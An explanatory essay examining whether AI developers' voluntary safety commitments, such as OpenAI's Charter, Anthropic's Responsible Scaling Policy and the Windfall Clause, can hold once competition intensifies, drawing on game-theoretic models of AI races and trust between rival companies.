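# Can ethical commitments that AI developers make before a race hold once the race is on?

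## What have AI developers promised, and what would it mean for a promise to hold?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made public promises since at least 2018. They have promised to pause if their safeguards fall behind their models, to refuse work on weapons and to publish safety tests. OpenAI also promised to help a rival that was ahead. Nearly all of these promises were voluntary. Some writers argue that developers have to agree on such promises before competition becomes intense, because afterwards keeping them would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. Whether these writers are right depends on what has happened to the promises so far and on what counts as keeping one.

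### Who the developers are and what they compete for

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (which includes Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. There are also Chinese frontier developers, such as Zhipu. Nvidia, best known for the chips that the others train on, has signed several of the same documents.

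These companies compete for customers and for the capital to train the next model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. In a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

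Developers also compete for staff, who can leave over a company's ethics as well as its pay. In 2018 dozens of Google employees resigned over a Pentagon project, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. And developers compete for the favour of governments, which buy their products and can regulate them. In Washington that favour depends in large part on competition with China. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the White House had prioritised rapid innovation without guardrails to try to beat China, and it widened government testing of new models only in the spring of 2026. A developer that proposes to slow down can expect to be told that it is giving away the American lead.

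People in the field call the result race dynamics. Each developer gains by moving faster than the others, and so is tempted to spend less on safety. Suppose two developers each have a new model, and three more months of testing would make either model a good deal safer. If both wait, neither loses ground, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers and perhaps its investors. Each therefore has a reason to release now, whatever the other does. Both release, although they might have preferred that both wait. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each gains by not holding back.

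*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quoted Elon Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor that keeps racing will crush one that does not. In the same article, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said that a team that cuts corners on safety raises its own chance of a private gain by raising everyone's chance of harm. He added that this makes sense only for a team that expects to get a disproportionate share of the benefits of racing.

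Not everyone accepts that safety and speed conflict. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE told Conn that companies which take safety standards seriously will find ways to build trust in their products. Basu quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, making much the same point at the White House in September 2026: "Safety is how trust is earned." They are probably right about some safety work, since customers do not want an AI system that leaks their data. But a developer has commercial reasons to do that work even without a promise. The promises that matter for the argument about timing are those that are unprofitable to keep.

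### Kinds of promise

A commitment, promise or pledge is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something. Commitments differ in how much they depend on what other companies do.

A unilateral commitment is one a developer says it will keep whatever its rivals do. Google made one in 2018 when it listed weapons among the AI applications it would not pursue.

A conditional commitment applies only if rivals do the same or while some other condition holds. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical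 trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies jointly committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme circumstances, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Those are circumstances in which no available measure can keep the risk below a threshold fixed in advance.

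An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. It can be unilateral or joint. The idea took shape in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a worked example. The developer chooses a "tripwire", here a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It promises to offer any model with that ability only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it must not release the model or even keep it. In practice that probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

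Conditional commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about the risk can sign the same text. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can agree with someone who never expects them about what should happen if one appears. This also has a consequence for timing.

A developer that thinks the threshold for acting on a commitment is far off gives up almost nothing when it makes the commitment, though it may have to give up more later. Anthropic was open about this in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), where it wrote that the commitments "do not alter current uses of Claude".

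A developer's safety framework is its published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Nine of them had conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight had conditions for halting its development. METR listed no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model at all in some circumstances.

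Many promises also contain an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its own promise, usually because a rival has not made or kept a similar one. For example, a developer might promise to hold back any model that fails a certain test, unless a competitor has already released a similar model without safeguards. Such a clause protects a careful developer from losing its place to a careless one, but it also means that one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Some escape clauses do not depend on rivals. In a passage that the Carnegie Endowment quotes, Google DeepMind wrote that if its safeguards were not ready it would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols".

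### The main promises, and how early they were

The promises and statements of principle that come up most often are these:

- 2017: the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 that includes cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety.
- 2018: the OpenAI Charter, with the promise to assist a safety-conscious rival.
- June 2018: Google's AI Principles, with the promise not to build weapons.
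- 2023: the White House commitments, in which Meta, Google, OpenAI and others promised safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with the promise to pause if safeguards fall behind.
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in Seoul.
- September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

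Unlike the other items, the Asilomar principles set out what developers should do without committing any particular company to do it. Their full text appears in a resolution on LegiScan, a database of American legislation. The White House commitments of 2023 came in two rounds. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in the second.

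None of these texts was legally binding when the companies agreed to them. The 2026 accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). California's Senate Bill 53 has made part of the older promises legally binding by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

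OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, before the commercial race began. It was then a non-profit laboratory with no commercial AI product, and it wrote of "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race" as a future worry. By the time Anthropic published its RSP in 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT (in November 2022), and the two companies and Google were already competing for users. The RSP therefore preceded only the later stages of the race, with their trillion-dollar valuations.

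Even the early promises did not clearly precede the race. Conn wrote in August 2017 of signs that an AI race might already be under way, with companies in China trying to catch up with American and European ones. Google's promise about weapons came early in the race to sell chatbots, but after Google had already developed AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. Kelleher described the principles as following months of controversy over that work, including a petition that thousands of employees signed.

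Unless "early" has a fixed meaning, anyone who argues that promises must come early can always say that a broken promise came too late, and no evidence could count against the argument. A fairer test is to call a promise early if the developer made it before it had customers, investors or contracts that it would lose by keeping it. By this test, OpenAI's 2018 promise was early, Google's promise about weapons was not, and Anthropic's RSP falls in between, because Anthropic had investors and customers but no model near the RSP's capability thresholds.

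### Three questions to ask of a promise

A promise can fail in more than one way, so we need to ask whether its text is still in place, whether the developer followed it, and whether the developer ever faced a real test of it, meaning an occasion when keeping it would mean losing money, time, a contract or its lead.

The text of a promise is the easiest thing to check, because developers publish it and outsiders can keep dated copies. Rewording a promise doesn't break it if the central commitment remains. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and Google announced its 2018 principles with "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had reached version 2.2 and still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It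 is less clear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival still stands. OpenAI left it out of the new principles it issued in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported, but the Charter containing it was still on the company's website in June.

Conduct is harder to judge because the company holds much of the evidence. An if-then commitment works only if the developer's tests would detect that a model had crossed the tripwire. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it after different prompting, further training, or with better tools. A developer that puts little effort into testing can therefore keep to the letter of its promise for a long time. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities.

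Commitments differ widely in how hard they are to keep. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next level of safeguards in time. That hiring costs real money, but a fast-growing company can bear the expense, and better security is worth having in any case. Holding back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one is much harder.

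An unchanged text and a clean record are not enough to show that a promise has held. In a hypothetical case, a company promises not to release any model that scores above 80 on a test of help with biological weapons until it has a filter that blocks such help. Its best model scores 20 in the first year and 45 in the second, and the company releases both on schedule. The promise is still on its website, word for word, and an auditor would find no breach. But apart from running the test, the company has acted just as it would have without the promise.

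In the third year a model scores 85. The filter needs another four months, a rival plans to release a similar model next week, and a large customer will sign with whichever company delivers first. The company may wait and lose the contract, release the model anyway, or raise the threshold to 90 a few days before the release. An outsider could not have predicted its choice from the previous two years of compliance, and its own managers may not have known either.

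## Why might norms have to be agreed before competition intensifies?

A company that has just finished a dangerous model and has a customer waiting is badly placed to decide how careful companies should be. Some writers conclude that developers should settle the question earlier, while none of them has much to lose from the answer. They give several independent arguments for this.

### Nobody knows yet who will win

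The best-known argument comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody can favour the rich or the talented, because nobody knows whether she will be either. Rawls's veil was a thought experiment, but Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argued in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that people are partly behind a real one with advanced AI, because nobody is sure when or where it will be developed, or by whom.

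Suppose five developers have an equal chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion a year in profit. If the winner keeps everything, each has a one-in-five chance of the whole trillion. If they agree to split it, each is certain to get $200 billion. The average is the same, but the certain sum is better for anyone who values the first billions more than the last. Bostrom and colleagues think most actors do, and that the same is true of power. Most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. So nearly everyone should favour some insurance-like scheme that spreads the gains.

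This works less well for companies than for people. An investor with shares in all five developers is already insured against any one of them losing, and a venture capitalist who backed only one probably wanted a chance at the whole trillion dollars. The veil of ignorance is also thin, because developers have their own views of how likely they are to win. If each puts its chance at one half, splitting the market looks like giving up an expected $500 billion for $200 billion. Any of them can reject the deal on the basis of that estimate, even though the estimates can't all be right.

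A deal that is fair among five companies may also be unfair to everyone else. Nick Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the risk from it. They argue that, in fairness, she should also get a share of the benefits. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had already proposed a norm that would cover her, which he called the common good principle. It holds that developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with ethical ideals that most people could accept. He wanted people to state the principle early so that it would have time to become entrenched.

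*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) defends a similar conclusion on moral grounds, including human rights and global economic justice. Those grounds are as good after the race as before it. A company that doesn't know whether it will be ahead also has a selfish reason to agree, which disappears once it knows that it is.

The weaker side's bargaining power could disappear quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example in which growth keeps accelerating and two economies follow the same path, one of them a unit of time behind. If the follower's economy has size e^(t²) at time t and the leader's has size e^((t+1)²), the leader's is e^(2t+1) times larger, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. By then the follower has little to offer in exchange for a share of the gains.

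### A distant obligation is cheap

Bostrom also suggested in his book that a company could promise to give humanity as a whole any profits above a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year. He thought this promise would cost almost nothing, because hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling.

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed the idea into a contract. In their illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond that. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), would owe about $488 billion for that year.

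What would it cost to sign such a contract in 2019? O'Keefe and colleagues give the company a 1% chance of ever reaching those profits, assume that it would then pay the same sum every year for ever, and discount future payments at 10% a year. The expected cost comes to $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. Their method also gives a price for companies that sign later:

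| When the company signs | Chance of the windfall | Years to first payment | Expected cost at signing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long before anyone has won | 1% | 41 | $0.65 billion |
| As one of two likely winners | 50% | 10 | $851 billion |
| After it has won | 100% | 0 | $4.9 trillion |

The contract is the same in every row, but it costs the winner about 7,500 times as much as the early signatory. The winner's certainty of success accounts for a factor of 100, and the shorter wait for profits accounts for a factor of 75. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warned that "the clock is ticking". For the largest developers, the cost of signing has been rising for some time, since OpenAI's investors presumably don't expect to wait until 2060 for large profits.

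The clause would also be much easier to defend in court if directors signed it before a windfall looked likely. Directors have to act in the interests of their company, and courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American corporations, ask whether a corporate gift was reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million. Those options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that did not make them excessive when Facebook granted them.

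Like the Windfall Clause, a promise to pause is easy to make while the danger is remote, as Anthropic acknowledged in its first RSP. But a pause is likely to be harder to keep to, however early the company promised it, because it delays a company that may still lose the race, while the Windfall Clause takes money from one that has already won and can afford to pay.

### Fewer signatures, and companies that are still taking shape

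An early agreement also needs fewer parties. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that larger groups find it harder to provide something that benefits all their members. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and the others are less likely to notice if one of them contributes nothing. Two laboratories can settle a matter by phone, whereas the Seoul commitments of 2024 required sixteen companies on several continents to agree.

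More rivals can also make a deal more attractive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) mathematically models the clause in a race where companies gain speed by giving up safety. Each additional competitor tends to narrow the gap between the leader and the runner-up, and both then give up more safety. As the race becomes more dangerous, companies gain more from a deal and will accept terms they would otherwise refuse. But the model leaves out the difficulty of negotiating, which was Olson's concern, so sixteen companies may have more reason to agree than two and still fail to do so.

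The remaining argument is that companies are easier to shape when they are young. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that to get people to cooperate and avoid an arms race, "you've got to develop the culture first". An early promise can help by attracting people who care about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect signatories to recruit researchers, win public goodwill and avoid hostile regulation more easily. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. A discount that large seems unlikely for AI researchers, since rival companies bid for them, but some clearly do care, as the 2018 resignations at Google showed.

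Staff who joined because of a promise will object if the company drops it, and investors who knew about the promise when they bought shares have little reason to complain if the company keeps it. But both effects weaken as the company grows. If it expands tenfold during a race, most of its staff will have joined after the race began, and its newer investors will have paid a price that assumes it will do well.

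### What can anyone sensibly promise so early?

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the main difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. In 2018, for example, nobody could have written a useful list of requests that a chatbot should refuse. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

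One reply is that some principles make sense whatever form the technology takes. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), it is too soon to say which forms of advanced AI people will create, and people behind a veil of ignorance would probably choose different rules for each form. But they would probably want any AI to be designed to reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, and they would want to rule out actions that benefit nobody. The Windfall Clause also avoids the dilemma, because it depends only on a company's profits and the size of the world economy and so requires no forecast of what AI will do.

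Another reply is to agree early on a few rules that can be changed later. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global AI charter, starting with one for the European Union. Political institutions would adopt a minimal set of ethical and legal constraints on AI and a standing process for revising them based on evidence.

These replies work best for promises that don't demand much. Almost any company could endorse the common good principle, and a clever spokesman could reconcile almost any conduct with it. Bostrom wrote that a vague version would do at first, but that people would eventually have to turn it into specific, verifiable requirements. By then, each company could work out what it would lose under each requirement. An early agreement on principles therefore leaves much of the hard bargaining until after the race has begun.

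### Who signs, and who does not

Outsiders learn little from a company's decision to make a promise that costs almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that signing the Windfall Clause would be a costly signal of good intentions, but they also rely on its low cost to persuade companies to sign. They note that managers who look after their shareholders should be less willing to sign the more likely they think a windfall is. A signature is therefore some evidence that the company does not expect to pay.

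Their solution is to make the company's sincerity matter less. The clause would be a legal contract, and signatories would owe small sums well before they reached windfall profits. These payments would get the company used to paying and give a court evidence that it had intended to be bound. That may be enough for the Windfall Clause, but it doesn't help with the main promises developers have actually made, none of which was legally binding at the time.

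Even a sincere promise binds only the companies that make it, and neither Anthropic nor xAI existed when OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. Metzinger thinks safety standards can work only if they bind every country doing the research, because otherwise companies will move the work to countries with lax rules, much as they move profits to tax havens. He also thinks countries are highly unlikely to agree on such standards under present incentives.

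Bostrom described how a voluntary promise might come to bind everyone. Responsible developers could adopt the common good principle first, a wider group could endorse it later, and governments could then write it into law and treaties. A law such as California's Senate Bill 53 binds newcomers even if they never promised anything.

A company that binds itself may also fall behind existing rivals, because investors can expect a better return from a company that has promised nothing. A less careful developer may take the lead as a result. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They suggest that signatories could pay in shares instead of cash and still raise money by issuing new shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

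This probably wouldn't work. If the new shares are exempt from the obligation, a company can issue so many that hardly any of the windfall is left to give away. If they aren't exempt, investors will still prefer the rival.

Bova and colleagues have a better answer, a clause that takes effect only once all competitors have signed, so no company loses anything by signing first. But a single refusal releases everyone, and new companies count as competitors too, so a company founded next year could veto the agreement.

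### Might it be easier to agree late?

The argument may also have the timing backwards. Companies may refuse to give anything up to guard against a danger they cannot see, and become more willing once they can. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, when the race was well under way.

Bova and colleagues used their model to compare a clause that companies sign early, before anyone knows who is ahead, with one they sign late, when they all know how capable the others are. They found that companies often have more reason to sign the late clause.

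A numerical example from their model shows why. Suppose the leader is only slightly ahead and has cut so many corners that its system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, which would destroy the prize's entire value. If the prize is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5. Suppose also that the leader values each dollar it gives away under the clause at 60 cents.

If all the companies had pledged the entire prize early, none would gain by winning, so none would cut corners. The leader's expected payoff would then be 0.6. But in this case a pledge of 62.5% is enough to make full safety worthwhile, and it raises the leader's expected payoff to 0.75. A leader that had signed the full pledge early would therefore want to bargain it down, but would still prefer it to no pledge at all. This is why Bova and colleagues regard an early pledge as credible.

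This result holds only if the race is close. If the leader is so far ahead that it would win even with full safety, its expected payoff is 1 without a clause and only 0.6 with the early one, so it would rather leave. In the model, its leaving doesn't reduce safety. But O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to share the proceeds of AI, and the company with the most secure lead has the strongest reason not to share them.

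Unlike the companies in the model, real companies also disagree about how dangerous the race is, so a warning that convinces one developer may not convince another. Bova and colleagues do not recommend waiting. Persuading every competitor may take a long time, and companies in the model take the fewest risks while none knows its own or its rivals' capabilities.

### Who can change the promise afterwards?

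The arguments for agreeing early all depend on what happens once companies learn where they stand. Rawls required people behind the veil of ignorance to choose only principles they could expect to honour in whatever position they turned out to have. A company that signs an early promise because it demands little at the time has not considered whether it could keep that promise in any position. Unless something prevents the company from revising the promise later, an agreement that was possible only because companies did not know their positions may end once they do.

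A unilateral promise is the easiest to change, since the company that made it can amend it alone. A joint promise is somewhat stronger if the other signatories have to consent to changes, although companies under the same pressure may all be glad to consent. Agreements can also fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Bostrom and colleagues warn that existing ones "might fray" if conditions change rapidly during a transition to superintelligence.

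Under the Windfall Clause, the organisations that distribute the money would be parties to the contract and could sue for it, but they would be suing one of the most powerful companies in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the company might find loopholes, outlast any legal challenge, or bribe and threaten judges. They suggest giving the distributors a stake in the company, making it pay their lawyers, and giving them access to any AI that would help it in court. Nobody knows whether these measures would be enough. *England & Wales & Windfalls* is part of a series on whether the clause would be legally viable in seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

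Ruling out revision altogether would also be a mistake, because rules that people write in ignorance will contain errors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI systems that could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. O'Keefe and colleagues face a small version of this problem, since a government might tax the windfall that a company had already promised to give away. They propose that an independent body decide whether the tax replaces the promise. The company could ask that body for a change but could not make one itself.

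## What do models of a race predict about promises?

Several researchers have built mathematical models of AI races, which can show what happens to an early promise once companies learn whether they are ahead or behind. The models can help identify which features of a race make a promise worth keeping, but they cannot forecast what a particular company will do, because their inputs are mostly invented.

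### Choosing how careful to be before anyone knows who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

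A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters relative to dropping precautions. If µ is 10, capabilities can differ by up to ten points, and a team gains one point by dropping every precaution. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution can make up for any difference in capability.

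If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be.

What does a team gain by lowering its safety by a small amount ε? Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now ε more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n and therefore

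s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero.

If each team learns its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and its capability is 2/3 on average, so its average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 67%.

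If all capabilities are public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

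The risk of disaster with two teams and µ = 1 is then:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, but this seems to give only limited support to early promises. The teams in the "no team knows" column choose once and cannot reconsider, while real companies learn how they are doing and most can change their minds.

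For example, suppose that two teams with e = 1 both promise a safety level of 0.5, and then learn that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. If both keep the promise, the weaker team loses and gets nothing. If it cuts its safety to just under 0.3 while the leader keeps its promise, it wins and gets almost 0.3. The leader anticipates this and cuts its own safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. Learning the capabilities would have made this race safer only if the lead had been greater than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. The pressure here comes from the team that is behind, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in human players.

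So in the model, choosing early reduces risk only if nobody can revise the choice later. Armstrong and colleagues did not model binding promises, but they are easy to add. Suppose neither team can go below a safety level of 0.5, whatever it learns. The weaker team then can't overtake the leader by dropping below 0.5, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 plus its lead. In the example that is 0.7, for a risk of 30%. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is about 21%, less than half the risk under ignorance. Knowledge increases risk in the original model because teams are free to respond to it by lowering their safety levels.

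Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams and e = 1, the risk is 80% under ignorance and 83% in the other two cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is roughly what OpenAI's Charter promised. In the model, though, a runner-up gains from standing aside only if it doesn't much mind losing, and at e = 1 it gains nothing. The companies that most mind losing would therefore be the least likely to keep such a promise, even though theirs matter most.

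### How much trust does a promise need?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a simpler model with two companies. Each decides whether to develop AI responsibly or cut corners, and its payoff depends on what the other does. The letters below are from the paper, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Payoff to the company | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
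| --- | --- | --- |
| Company is careful | a = 6 | b = 0 |
| Company cuts corners | c = 8 | d = 2 |

This is a collective action problem. A company gets 2 more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, but each gets 6 if neither cuts corners and only 2 if both do.

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it does better by being careful when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

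With these numbers that is never true. Even at p = 1, when a company is certain its rival will keep a promise, it still does better by breaking its own. So a promise that only makes companies trust each other will not change what they do here.

Now suppose that a company caught cutting corners loses customers or pays a fine, so that c falls from 8 to 4. The condition becomes p > 1/2, and trust starts to matter. Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, one for each quantity in the formula:

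- High trust: the company is more confident that its rival will be careful (p is higher).
- Shared upside: both gain more if both are careful (a is higher).
- Low exposure: a company that is careful alone loses less (b is higher).
- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting a careful rival (c is lower).
- Shared downside: both do worse if both cut corners (d is lower).

Once c is down to 4, raising a to 8, raising b to 1 or lowering d to 1 would each reduce the trust needed from a half to a third.

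An escape clause mainly reduces a company's exposure to cheating by its rival, raising its payoff in that case from 0 to close to 2. If c is 4, any trust in the rival is then enough for the company to keep its promise. If c is 8, the clause still protects the company from its rival but leaves it as tempted to cheat as before.

The payoffs can also change after the companies have made their promise. Askell and colleagues expect a close race to make cooperation harder, because the leaders gain more by getting ahead of a careful rival. If c rises from 4 to 5, a company has to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful before it is worth being careful itself. At 6, it has no reason to be careful even if it is certain that its rival will be. So a promise that made sense when the companies made it can stop making sense, even if neither has done anything wrong.

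Askell and colleagues think treating this game as a single round is probably too pessimistic. Real companies interact repeatedly, so they can build trust early and retaliate later. But if one leap in AI gave a company an unassailable lead, there might be no later round. The table also leaves out how hard it is to tell whether a rival has been careful. In practice companies can be more or less careful, and an agreement may not make clear how much care is enough.

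### What if breaking a promise has a price?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises directly. Two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B, which they share if they finish together. In each round, a developer plays SAFE, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed s (in the earlier model, s stood for safety). A developer that has played UNSAFE throughout suffers a disaster with probability p, in which case it loses everything it has won.

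If the prize is much bigger than any income along the way, the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows, in units of B/W:

| Payoff to the developer | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 1/2 | 0 |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s. Above this threshold, developers as a group prefer safety.

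Han and colleagues used a method from evolutionary biology to work out what developers will do. In a population of developers, each tends to copy others that are earning more. If the population is large, SAFE is favored when it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to play SAFE or not. That requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Disaster risks between these thresholds form a conflict zone, where developers would all be better off playing SAFE but drift towards UNSAFE. At a disaster risk of 50%, for instance, two SAFE developers get 0.5 each and two UNSAFE ones get 0.375 each. But if an UNSAFE developer faces a SAFE one, the UNSAFE developer gets 0.75 and the SAFE one gets nothing.

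Applying the condition from Askell and colleagues to these payoffs shows that trust alone cannot solve the problem in most of the conflict zone. Up to a disaster risk of 67%, UNSAFE has the higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to play SAFE. Trust can help only between 67% and 78%, the top quarter of the zone, and it has to be strong. At a risk of 70%, a developer would need to be about 82% sure that its rival would play SAFE.

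Han and colleagues regard UNSAFE development as desirable when the risk of disaster is below 33%. This threshold is so high because a disaster in their model wipes out only the winnings of the developer that caused it. If disasters also harmed the public, society would want safety at a much lower risk, but developers' incentives would stay the same. The range of risks where society's interests and developers' incentives conflict is therefore probably wider in reality than in the model.

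Han and colleagues then let developers promise to play SAFE. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and there are five strategies:

| Strategy | Promises? | What it plays | Punishes cheats? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE if the rival promises too, otherwise UNSAFE | No |
| AS-out | No | Always SAFE | No |
| AU-in | Yes | Always UNSAFE | No |
| AU-out | No | Always UNSAFE | No |
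| PS | Yes | SAFE if the rival promises too, otherwise UNSAFE | Yes |

AU-in developers promise to act safely and then break that promise. AS-in developers keep their promise but leave the burden of punishing those who break theirs to others. AU-out developers take risks openly, and nobody punishes them because they never promised anything.

Punishment slows the cheat down. Under peer punishment, the PS developer punishes the cheat and loses some of its own speed. Under institutional punishment, an outside body does this instead, so no developer loses speed by punishing and there is no PS strategy. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggest in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that real developers might refuse to share research with a cheat or damage its reputation among recruits.

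Suppose punishment cuts the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3, to 0.7, the punisher stays ahead. With these numbers, PS dominates in the lower part of the conflict zone and AS-out dominates at higher risks. But if punishing slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat keeps moving. Cheats then begin to appear in the population, because they can benefit from a careful rival's restraint with little to fear from punishment.

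A weak institution has a similar problem. If it cuts a cheat's speed by only 0.5, the cheat still moves as fast as an honest developer and avoids the cost of safety. Han and colleagues found less safety in the conflict zone with this penalty than with the larger one.

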